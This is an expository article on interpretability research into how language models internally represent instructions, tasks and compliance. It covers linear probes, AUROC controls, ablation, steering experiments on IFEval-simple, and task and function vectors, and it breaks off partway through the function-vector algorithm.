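# How language models represent instructions, tasks and compliance internally

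## Task identity, compliance and how they are measured inside a model

A large language model produces text one piece at a time. At each step it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from the text so far and uses them to choose the next piece. When a user makes a request, the activations carry information about it and, according to some studies, about whether the model will comply. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, disagree about whether one mechanism governs compliance with every instruction or different instructions depend on different mechanisms. Most of the experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Few test the largest commercial systems.

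### What a model might represent

Take the prompt "Write a resume. Do not use the word 'experience'." It is a shortened version of a test item from Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, which asks for a software engineer's resume and bans four words, "experience" among them. A model's activations might contain three different things about this prompt:

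- Task identity: the prompt asks for a resume and bans a word. This holds whether or not the model obeys.
- Future compliance: the resume that the model is about to write will, or will not, avoid the word.
- Compliance so far: the half-written resume already contains "experience", or does not yet.

A model could encode the ban well and still write "ten years of experience" in the second line. LLaMA-2-chat-7B, one of the four models that Heo and colleagues tested, obeyed bans of this sort only 19% of the time. Compliance so far is much easier to detect than future compliance, because anyone can search the text for the word. A study's "compliance signal" (information that separates followed from unfollowed instructions) may reflect either kind, and readers can usually tell which from where in the text the researchers looked.

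### Layers, positions and attention heads

These models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers and 896 numbers.

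In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one and transform it, and then a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, processes each position separately. Information flows only forward through the text, so at the word "resume" in the example the residual stream cannot hold anything about the ban, which comes later. At the last token of the prompt, it can hold information about the whole request, but the response does not exist yet, so any compliance signal there must concern future compliance. Heo and colleagues call this position the "first token", meaning the state just before the first word of the answer. They also made the model pick its most probable token at every step, so that each prompt had one response and one outcome to predict.

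Later in the sequence, the activations also reflect the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, distinguish the markers between the prompt and the response, the body of the response, and the token that ends it. Their responses came from a mix of existing datasets and text written by language models. A probe on the body of such a response therefore measures whether the text complies, whoever wrote it, not whether the model itself would have complied.

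### IFEval and the word "task"

Much of the research on compliance relies on IFEval to determine which responses comply. This benchmark, introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, uses 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check, such as including or avoiding given keywords, staying under a word count, using no commas, answering in JSON (a structured data format) and ending with an exact phrase. To create its 541 prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple requests, filtered out illogical combinations with a language model, had a model rephrase the rest for variety, and edited the results by hand.

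Even these checks can be wrong. If the prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model bolds the sentence, an exact text match fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold text. Zhou and colleagues report both a strict score and a loose one. The loose score accepts a response if any of eight versions of it passes, such as one with the asterisks stripped or the first line removed. It can wrongly accept a response that is too long, since removing a line can bring it under the word limit. In November 2023, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of the individual constraints on the strict score, and it satisfied every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts.

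The check also covers only the constraint, so a blank page passes the ban on "experience" even though it isn't a resume. Rocchetti and Ferrara object to IFEval-based probing on these grounds and instead grade each response against the whole prompt. Heo and colleagues kept the constraint separate from the rest of the task, but when they tried to change the model's behaviour, they had GPT-4 grade how well the responses did the rest of the task.

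Papers use "task" in incompatible ways. For Heo and colleagues, the task is "write a resume", and the ban on a keyword is an instance of an "instruction type". For Rocchetti and Ferrara, a task is a complete kind of prompt, such as generating a sentence without a given word. In work on function vectors, which are task representations extracted from prompts with examples, a task is an operation such as giving an antonym. In this section, the base request is the content asked for, such as the resume. The constraint type is the kind of checkable requirement, such as avoiding a keyword, and *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) also uses this term for IFEval's 25 kinds. When a paper reports that a result "generalizes across tasks", the tasks may be new base requests under a familiar constraint type, which is not evidence that different constraint types share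 a mechanism.

### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To train one for compliance, they run the model on a few hundred prompts, save the residual stream *h* at one position and layer, and let the model answer. A program then labels each answer as compliant or not. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score *w·h + b*. Training adjusts the weights until compliant cases score higher than the others. The weight vector *w* is a direction in activation space, which researchers can call a "compliance direction".

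Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two compliant prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-compliant ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The prompt at 0.9 scores above all three non-compliant ones, and the prompt at 0.4 scores above two of them, so the probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Accuracy can be misleading. If a model follows a constraint 90% of the time, a probe that always answers "compliant" is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

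### Why probes need controls

A high score shows that something in the activations goes with the label. It does not show what.

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, not because the model represents the answer. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorizing words. On part-of-speech tagging, a small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% accuracy on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe. The linear probe's result is therefore more informative, even though its accuracy on the real labels is 0.1 points lower. The representations came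 from ELMo, a 2018 language model, but the same reasoning applies to later models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the same formula.

For compliance, the greater danger is that a probe detects a property that correlates with the label, most obviously the constraint type. Heo and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-chat-7B succeeded 86% of the time at repeating a keyword often enough, 79% at including keywords, 76% at leaving placeholders, 24% at ending with a set phrase and 19% at avoiding forbidden words. With equal numbers of prompts per type, a probe that read only the constraint type and scored each prompt by that type's success rate would reach an AUROC of about 0.81. It would seem to predict compliance well, yet it couldn't tell which resumes would contain the required keyword "experience". Computing the AUROC separately for each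 constraint type would reveal the problem, because the probe would score exactly 0.5 within every type.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to build such a control. Its probes predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could predict success better than chance by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the predictive value of position and removes that of everything else. The real probes outperform the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same method would suit compliance probes if the labels were shuffled within each constraint type instead of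 each position.

Probes are hardest to interpret when two labels agree on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had models play a game in which the right move is to tell an ally a secret bit and to tell a rival its opposite. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so those trials alone can't determine which one a probe learns. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, a "truth" probe fitted only on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, though they also had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture may not account for the whole gain. Compliance probes can have a similar problem. If every training prompt bans its keyword, "the text contains the keyword" and "the text breaks the rule" are the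 same label, and a probe trained on it may give reversed results on prompts that require a keyword.

### Interventions: patching, ablation and steering

Even a well-controlled probe cannot establish whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test this, researchers change the activations and observe how the model behaves.

In activation patching, researchers run the model twice, for example once with the ban on "experience" and once without it, and copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the second response now avoids the word, the copied activation was sufficient to make the model follow the ban in that context. It may not be necessary, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere. Patching only part of an activation can also mislead, because the patch may change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Refit the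 Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which this happened.

To ablate a direction *w* of length one, researchers subtract the part of the activation *h* that lies along it, which gives *h′ = h − (h·w)w*. Jiang shows that a collapse in performance after ablation does not prove that the model needed whatever the probe had found. If an activation stores the same fact twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy, ablation leaves (0, *y*), and a newly trained probe recovers the fact from the second copy. Performance may fall or hold steady depending on which copy the model reads, but the activation still contains the fact either way. In every case that Jiang checked, the refitted probe recovered its original accuracy.

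Iterative nullspace projection addresses this by repeating the step. It fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Removing many directions is itself damaging, so the control is to remove the same number of random ones. Jiang tried this on parity, which means tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing single directions had little effect on two small pretrained models. Removing 256 probe directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, compared with less than 3% for random directions. Even then, the removal was mostly incomplete. These models are tiny and tracking parity is very different from following instructions, but the same methodological warning applies, that a null result from ablating one "compliance direction" means very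 little.

Steering adds a vector *v* during generation, *h′ = h + αv*, where α sets the strength. If adding *v* makes the model avoid "experience" more often, then *v* can influence compliance, but this doesn't show that the model relies on that direction without steering. Steering experiments also need a control with random vectors. *Who is In Charge?*, a study of conflicts between system and user instructions, found that steering in random directions raised compliance too.

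### Two forms of the single-mechanism hypothesis

Rocchetti and Ferrara frame the question as a contrast between task-specific skills, such as recognizing sentiment or formatting text, and a universal state of following whatever constraint the prompt sets. But "a universal mechanism" can mean at least two things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

The strong form of the hypothesis holds that one direction or component controls compliance with every instruction. The same mechanism would make the model avoid the word "experience", end an email with the right phrase, or keep to four paragraphs. The weak form holds that shared components identify the task the prompt sets, and separate skills then carry it out. The same components would recognize both the word ban and the required closing phrase, but the model could fail at either one and still succeed at the other.

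| Test | Strong form predicts | Weak form predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe transfer to new constraint types | A compliance probe works on types absent from its training data | Transfer is poor, except between types that draw on the same skill |
| Ablation | Removing one component or subspace lowers compliance for every type | Removing shared parts disrupts task selection broadly; removing a skill harms only the types that need it |
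| Steering | One vector raises compliance for all types, including new ones | Vectors work mainly for the constraint they came from, or its near relatives |
| Attention heads | The same heads decide whether the model obeys any instruction | The same heads carry task identity for many instructions, and execution depends on other parts |

In the last row, heads that carry task identity for many instructions support the weak form, but they support the strong form only if they also determine whether the model obeys. A model with no shared machinery would fail every test in the table and count against both forms.

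Researchers have had a similar dispute over whether models have a universal truth signal. Probes that detect a model's errors on one dataset often score above chance on another. However, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) concludes that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little similarity and do not transfer reliably. Modest transfer is therefore weak evidence for a universal signal.

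Failed transfer at one position doesn't settle the question either, because a common direction may be missing there but present at another position. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) describes probes for the roles that people play in a sentence. At the end of the sentence, probes on one set of activations reached 0.989 accuracy within a word pair such as doctor/nurse but fell below chance on pairs left out of training. At the token naming the person, probes on the full residual stream transferred weakly, with accuracies of 0.594 to 0.644. A fair test of the strong form therefore has to try several positions and layers.

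Comparing compliance directions without testing them is even riskier, because a direction can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to find it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for a single concept, whether a prompt announces a test of the model, from 36 pairs of wordings in ten models of up to 7 billion parameters. Two directions from the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but two from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Constraint types differ in wording almost by definition, so a low similarity between their directions is weak evidence of separate mechanisms until someone has measured how far rewording alone moves the direction for one type.

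## A direction that predicts whether an instruction will be followed

A model's activations may indicate whether it will comply with an instruction before it writes the first word of its answer. Heo and colleagues tested this with linear probes on four open-weight chat models. The probes predicted compliance fairly well on new base requests with familiar constraint types, but barely better than chance on new constraint types. This failure is evidence against the strong form of the single-mechanism hypothesis. The success on new requests is harder to interpret, because a probe could achieve it by recognizing the constraint type alone.

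### The dataset and the two splits

IFEval gives each constraint type its own set of about 20 base requests, so a probe trained on it could mistake the topic of a prompt for a sign of compliance. Heo and colleagues therefore built a variant called IFEval-simple. They generated 100 base requests with GPT-4, such as "Write a joke about programmers", and paired every request with the same five constraint types:

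- include given keywords
- avoid given words
- use a word at least a given number of times
- end with an exact phrase
- include at least a given number of placeholders in square brackets, such as "[name]"

One version of the joke has to include "humor", "code" and "life", another has to avoid "joke" and "programmers", and a third has to use "syntax" at least three times.

The researchers studied LLaMA-2-chat-7B, LLaMA-2-chat-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini-128k (3.8 billion parameters). They recorded each model's residual stream just before the response, in the middle of it and at its end, at an "early", a "middle" and a "last" layer. These were layers 16, 32 and 40 in the 13B model and layers 14, 26 and 32 in the others. The "early" layer is almost halfway through the network, and the experiment did not cover the layers before it.

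Heo and colleagues then tested whether the probes transfer to new requests by training them on 70 of the 100 requests and testing on the other 30, with the same constraint types in both sets. They tested transfer to new constraint types by training on four types and testing on the fifth, repeating this for each type in turn.

### Familiar constraints and new ones

The table gives the AUROC at the early layer, where the probes did best on new requests.

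| Model | New requests, before the response | New requests, mid-response | New requests, end of response | New constraint types, before the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The choice of layer made little difference on new requests except in Phi-3, whose score before the response fell from 0.88 at layer 14 to 0.65 at layer 32. Position mattered much more. Heo and colleagues suggest that the mid-response scores are low because activations there mostly concern the next word. They infer from the high scores before the response that models may already "know" whether they will comply.

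If the probe detects compliance, it should score higher after the response than before it, because the finished text shows whether the model complied. In all four models, it scored slightly lower. A probe that detects a fixed property of the prompt, such as its constraint type, should score about the same at both positions.

On new constraint types, the averages lie between 0.50 and 0.56. The highest score for a single type at the early layer is 0.67, for including keywords in LLaMA-2-chat-13B. That probe's training data contained a similar type, using a word often enough, so a little transfer would not be surprising. Phi-3 scored 0.63 on including keywords, but it missed a required keyword in only about six responses, too few for a precise estimate. The two 7B models scored 0.50 and 0.55 on the same type.

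Scores on a single instruction type are noisy even when there are more failures. LLaMA-2-chat-7B avoided the forbidden words in 19 of about 102 prompts. With those numbers, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A score of 0.44 or 0.57 on one type is therefore compatible with guessing, and the test could easily miss a weak signal common to all types. It does rule out a signal on new types anywhere near as strong as the one on new requests, at least for linear probes at these positions and layers.

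Four training types may be too few for a probe to learn what they share. To check, Heo and colleagues expanded the dataset to 23 constraint types in eight categories, with 20 requests per type. The average AUROC before the response, again at the early layer, was 0.52, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.57 for the four models, in the order of the table. Scores for individual categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but the extremes depend on one or two responses. Mistral's 0.94 was for the ban on commas, which it followed 6% of the time, or about once in 20 prompts. The 13B model's 0.12 was for answering in a specified language, which it did about twice.

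Heo and colleagues conclude that a "global" instruction-following dimension may not exist. This caveat became more prominent over time. In the October 2024 version, they did not mention the failure on new instruction types in the abstract, and in the introduction they described the direction as "a fundamental aspect of instruction adherence". In the later conference poster, *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025), they report the success on new requests and the failure on new instruction types in the same sentence.

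### How far the constraint type alone would go

Pairing every constraint type with the same requests prevents the probe from exploiting the topic, but it can still exploit the constraint type. Heo and colleagues report the success rates below but not the second-to-last row, which follows from those rates and gives the AUROC of a score based on constraint type alone.

| | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
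|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a word often enough | 86% | 92% | 91% | 100% |
| Include keywords | 79% | 87% | 86% | 94% |
| Include placeholders | 76% | 80% | 51% | 87% |
| Avoid given words | 19% | 28% | 36% | 32% |
| End with a phrase | 24% | 17% | 27% | 14% |
| AUROC from the type alone | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of the actual probe | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

If LLaMA-2-chat-7B were given 100 prompts of each of the five types, it would comply with 284 and fail on 216, which makes 61,344 pairs of one compliant and one non-compliant prompt. Each prompt's score is the success rate of its type. Prompts about word frequency have the highest score, so each of the 86 compliant ones outranks the 202 failures under the other four types. Each also ties with the 14 failures under its own type, and a tie counts as half, which gives 86 × (202 + 7) = 17,974 correctly ranked pairs. The same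 count for the other types brings the total to 49,572, or 0.81 of all pairs.

In general, if type *i* has success rate *pᵢ* and every type has the same number of prompts,

AUROC = Σᵢ *pᵢ* · [ Σⱼ (1 − *pⱼ*) + ½(1 − *pᵢ*) ] / [ Σᵢ *pᵢ* · Σₖ (1 − *pₖ*) ],

where *j* runs only over types with a lower success rate than *i*, and *k* over all types.

The type-only score is higher than the probe's in every model, although for Phi-3 this depends on including the word-frequency type, which the model never failed. Without that type, Phi-3's type-only score is 0.88, the same as the probe's. Type-only scores also rank the four models in the same order as the probes' scores, with Mistral lowest and Phi-3 highest, and would be exactly 0.5 on a new constraint type. The hypothesis that the probes detect constraint type can therefore account for their high scores on new requests, their chance-level scores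 on new types, and the differences between models.

The probes may still detect more than the type. They have thousands of weights and only a few hundred training prompts, so they inevitably fit some noise, which lowers their scores on new data. A probe could therefore combine a real compliance signal with an imperfect estimate of the type and still score 0.77. We can't tell from the reported scores whether the probes do this or only recognize the type.

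All of this assumes that Heo and colleagues computed the AUROC over all five types together, which is unclear from the paper. They describe splitting "the data by the task dimension", which suggests one training set and one test set, each containing every type. They also mark Phi-3's score for the word-frequency type as missing in the test on new types, since AUROC is undefined for a type without failures, but they mark no score as missing in the results on new requests. But they write that the probes do well "when the instruction type remains consistent", which could mean that they trained and tested a separate probe for each type and then averaged the scores.

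If the AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 is an average over separate instruction types, differences in success rate between types can't explain it, and it would be good evidence that activations predict which resumes will break the ban on "experience". Together with the failure on new types, that would suggest several compliance signals, each specific to a constraint. If the AUROC comes from pooling the types, the experiment may not have found a compliance signal at all. In either case, the results don't support the strong form of the claim.

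Heo and colleagues also plot the activations in two dimensions, using principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variation. Compliant and non-compliant prompts separate fairly clearly for the three keyword types. But in LLaMA-2-chat-7B, prompts that forbid words make up about 70% of the failures among these types and only 10% of the successes, so a plot that merely separated "avoid these words" from "include these words" would look much the same. The separation becomes less clear when the researchers add the other two constraint types. They attribute this to different geometries for different types, but we would also expect it if each type simply formed its own cluster.

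One remedy is to compute a separate AUROC for each instruction type, but IFEval-simple is rather small for that. In a test set of 30 requests, LLaMA-2-chat-7B avoids the forbidden words in about six, and with so few, the AUROC from random guessing has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Several hundred requests per type would be better. Researchers could also subtract each type's average activation before training the probe, so that the probe cannot rely on differences between the averages.

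Even a good within-type score could come from a signal about difficulty, which need not be the mechanism that decides whether the model obeys. The resume prompt bans four words that belong naturally in a resume, while the joke prompt bans two. A probe could learn that longer lists and more obvious words are harder to avoid, and it would then predict compliance on new requests. This would be more useful than knowing the type, since a developer whose product always imposes the same constraint needs to know which requests will fail.

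### Steering along the direction

Heo and colleagues also tested whether their direction influences behaviour. They steered with the weights of a probe at the position just before the response, for every prompt, including those on which the model already complied. They chose the last layer because results there depended less on steering strength. As a control, they steered in random directions. The table gives the share of responses that satisfied the constraint.

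| Model | No steering | Random direction | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The probe direction raised compliance in all four models, by 2 to 6 percentage points. IFEval-simple has about 500 prompts, so the gain in LLaMA-2-chat-7B is roughly ten responses. Random directions lowered compliance by 2 to 8 points, so the difference between the last two columns overstates the improvement. This control still shows that disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction is not enough to raise compliance.

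Steering improved compliance without making the models worse at the base request. The quality ratio, based on GPT-4's grades from 0 to 9, stayed at 0.87 in LLaMA-2-chat-7B and rose by 0.02 or 0.03 in the other models. In one example, the model had to write a resume with three given keywords. Its original response contained one of them, and the steered response contained all three.

There are several reasons to treat the gains cautiously. Heo and colleagues fitted the direction on all of IFEval-simple and then steered the same prompts. In a footnote visible on the poster, they report also fitting it on 70% of the data and steering the remaining 30%, with results that were "similar but slightly worse", but they give no figures there. The standard deviations in the paper come from three runs with different random seeds, so they do not measure how much the result would change with other prompts.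 The Phi-3 baseline is also inconsistent. It is 0.71 in the table of steering results, but the success rates for the five constraint types average 0.65. This difference is larger than the 3 points that Phi-3 gained from steering.

The intervention changed the output of the last layer, which limits what it can reveal about mechanism, because no later layer processes that output. If the researchers changed it only at the position just before the response, they could influence the rest of the text only by changing the first word. A different first word can affect whether the response complies, but that does not show that the model uses this direction to control compliance.

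More importantly for the single-mechanism hypothesis, the experiment did not test the direction on new constraint types. The 70/30 version still used the same five types for fitting and steering, so the results do not show whether the direction would help a model obey a word limit, for example. Heo and colleagues break the results down by type and report that the probe direction repaired failures and preserved successes more often than random directions did. This is some evidence against the idea that the direction merely encodes constraint type, since a direction that only encoded "include words" should interfere with the constraint that forbids words. But random steering did harm on average, so a direction could beat it just by doing less harm.

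### The link to phrasing

To find out what the direction represents, Heo and colleagues changed prompts in three ways: making the base request more or less familiar, changing the difficulty of the constraint, and rewording the prompt. For each kind of change, they wrote five modified versions of each original prompt and took the difference between the original's activation and the average activation of the five. They then computed the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe direction. A high similarity means that this kind of change moves the activation along the direction that predicts compliance.

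Rewording aligned with the direction more closely than the other two changes did. The researchers conclude that the direction has more to do with how a prompt encodes the instruction than with how hard the instruction is, and they suggest this is why rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can improve compliance.

The evidence connecting phrasing with compliance is thin, because the figure covers 20 prompts, all of them forbidding words, in the two LLaMA-2 models. Testing the connection would require rewording many prompts, recording which responses changed from failure to success, and checking whether the activations of those prompts had moved further along the direction than the rest.

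The type-only explanation also fits this result. IFEval-simple states each kind of constraint in stock phrases, such as "Do not include the following keywords", "Make sure to include the keywords" and "must end with the exact phrase". A direction that distinguishes constraint types in this dataset will therefore partly encode wording, and rewording a prompt could easily move the prompt's activation along that direction. Noël's finding that changes in wording alone can produce quite different probe directions strengthens this concern. Using many wordings for each constraint type would help to separate the effect of type from that of wording.

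### Stronger baselines for predicting success

Other researchers have trained probes on the last part of the prompt to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They have mostly studied problem solving rather than checkable constraints, but using some of their baselines would resolve the questions that remain open with IFEval-simple.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested a linear probe on 444 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Using the activation at the last token of the prompt, the probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and a probe given only the prompt's length reached 0.657. The study therefore also removes the part of each activation that can be linearly predicted from prompt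 length. Compliance researchers could do the same with constraint type by subtracting the average activation for each type. This control removes only the chosen property, so a probe may still identify hard problems by their subject matter.

Alongside its activation probes, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a baseline classifier on the words of the prompt, weighted by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF), with no access to the model. This baseline would be especially informative on IFEval-simple, because it would identify the constraint type from phrases such as "exact phrase" or "square brackets" and could then predict compliance about as well as the type-only score. An activation probe would have to do better than this baseline to show that the model's internal state adds any information.

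The same study compares linear probes with small neural networks. For ordinary generation, the networks did about as well as the linear probes or slightly better. The gap was larger for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, at its high reasoning setting. In predicting whether the majority of five answers would be correct, the network reached an AUROC of 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64. Heo and colleagues tried only linear probes, so their negative result on new constraint types does not rule out a shared signal that a linear probe misses. But a more flexible probe would need a control like Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

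Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, comes closest to providing the control that the compliance results need. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The prompts never mentioned the ban, so the model had to learn it from training. Agarwal then trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out, using 900 dishes for training and 100 others for testing.

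How well the probes appear to work depends heavily on the baseline. The best probe, a small neural network at layer 24, was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% for always giving the more common answer across all ingredients. But recipes left out heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19%, so a predictor that gives the usual answer for each ingredient, without looking at the activations, is right 77.4% of the time. Both probes at layer 8 matched this predictor exactly on every ingredient, so they had learned nothing about individual dishes. At layer 24, the best linear probe beat it by 4.2 percentage points and the small network by 6.4. Almost all of the network's gain came from soy sauce and sugar, which had the most balanced outcomes.

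Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than either probe. Agarwal also points out that the remaining signal may just be about the dish, since a model does not need a ban to leave soy sauce out of a pancake recipe. The figures support this suspicion. The fine-tuned models omitted all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes, but the probed recipes left out garlic only 19% of the time, so they look more like the recipes of a model without the ban. If so, the probes predicted ordinary cooking habits, and the gain of 6.4 points is not evidence about compliance. The baseline is still useful for other studies. Agarwal's ingredients correspond to the constraint types in IFEval-simple, and accounting for the ingredients' different success rates removed about two thirds of the probe's apparent advantage.

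Another approach is to test whether a model that represents the request more clearly is more likely to carry it out. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) does this with world action models, which choose a robot's actions from images and an instruction. Its probes use the model's activations on the first image to identify the object that the instruction refers to, so they detect which task was requested, not whether the model will comply. The study ran 36 instructions 20 times each on two versions of a model, one of which had extra training in following instructions. Over all scenes, the version with extra training succeeded 47.8% of the time and the original 11.1%. That difference alone could produce a correlation between probe accuracy and success, so the analysis controls for model version. Instructions with a higher probe score were still more likely to succeed. However, some instructions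 may be easier both to decode and to carry out, and the control does not rule this out.

Behavioural results from newer models are another reason to analyse constraint types separately. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares Qwen3 models on IFEval with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. The effect differs between constraints, which the paper sorts into "planning", "precision" and "neutral" groups. This grouping is post hoc, and the Hunyuan models used as a check gave it only directional support. Still, a single average over constraint types would hide such differences, just as a pooled AUROC may hide the differences in success rates. Uncertainty estimates raise a related problem, because a model's confidence in its answer to the base request can differ from its confidence that it will respect the constraint. Heo, Xiong and colleagues, who also created IFEval-simple,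 examined such estimates in a separate paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2024), which they describe as the first systematic evaluation of its kind.

Researchers can't simply repeat the original experiment on today's strongest models, because they need examples of failure to train a probe. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that advanced models score close to the maximum on IFEval but are not necessarily reliable in real use. If a model satisfies a constraint 98% of the time, 100 prompts yield two failures, and an AUROC based on two failures is almost meaningless. A new version of the experiment would need harder instances of each constraint, adjusted until the model fails about half the time on every type. This would provide enough failures for training, and because success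 rates would be equal across types, a probe that recognized only the constraint type would have an AUROC of 0.5.

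## Task vectors and function vectors extracted from examples

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually answer "dirty", although the prompt doesn't ask for antonyms. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. In 2023, two groups of researchers found that the model condenses such examples into an activation. When they moved this activation to a prompt with no examples, the model gave antonyms there too. These experiments test how the model represents which task to do, not whether it complies. They matter for the single-mechanism hypothesis because they are fairly direct evidence that many tasks share internal mechanisms.

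### Replacing the examples with one activation

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model first works out the task and then applies it to the query, which is the last input in the prompt. An ordinary run mixes the two, because the final arrow can draw on both the examples and the query at every layer. The researchers separated them by using two runs:

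1. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, as in "hot → cold, big → small, plum →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after layer *L*. This vector, θ, is the task vector.
2. They ran the model on the real query alone, "clean →", replaced the residual stream at the arrow after layer *L* with θ, and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query keeps "clean" out of θ, and the second prompt contains no examples, so the model can get the task only from θ. Hendel and colleagues chose *L* for each model by measuring accuracy on separate data, and the best layer was always an intermediate one.

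They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven open-weight models: LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. On average, the task vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. The query alone gave only 10–20%. Results for LLaMA 13B show how much the tasks differ:

| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Query with examples |
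|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The antonym task is a convenient illustration but not the strongest evidence, because models often answer a bare "happy →" with an antonym anyway. GPT-J gave the right antonym 43% of the time with no examples, 68% with the vector and 78% with examples. In Pythia 2.8B, the vector for translating English into Spanish reached only 26% accuracy, compared with 76% with examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if accuracy with the vector is higher than with the query alone and close to accuracy with examples. By that standard, Pythia 2.8B has no English-to-Spanish vector at this position.

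Hendel and colleagues also gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from examples of the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For the other two pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, so these results suggest that the model has mostly extracted the task from them by layer *L*.

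### Building a function vector from attention heads

A task vector is a whole residual stream state, which contains much besides the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token. They first tried a cruder method, averaging the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and adding the average to a prompt without examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Using individual heads had a much stronger effect.

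Write *aⱼ(p)* for the output of head *j* at the last token of prompt *p*. The algorithm has five steps.

**Average each head's output over a task.** For task *t*, the researchers collected a set *Pₜ* of prompts that the model answers correctly, and computed

*āⱼ(t) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σₚ aⱼ(p)*, with *p* running over *Pₜ*.

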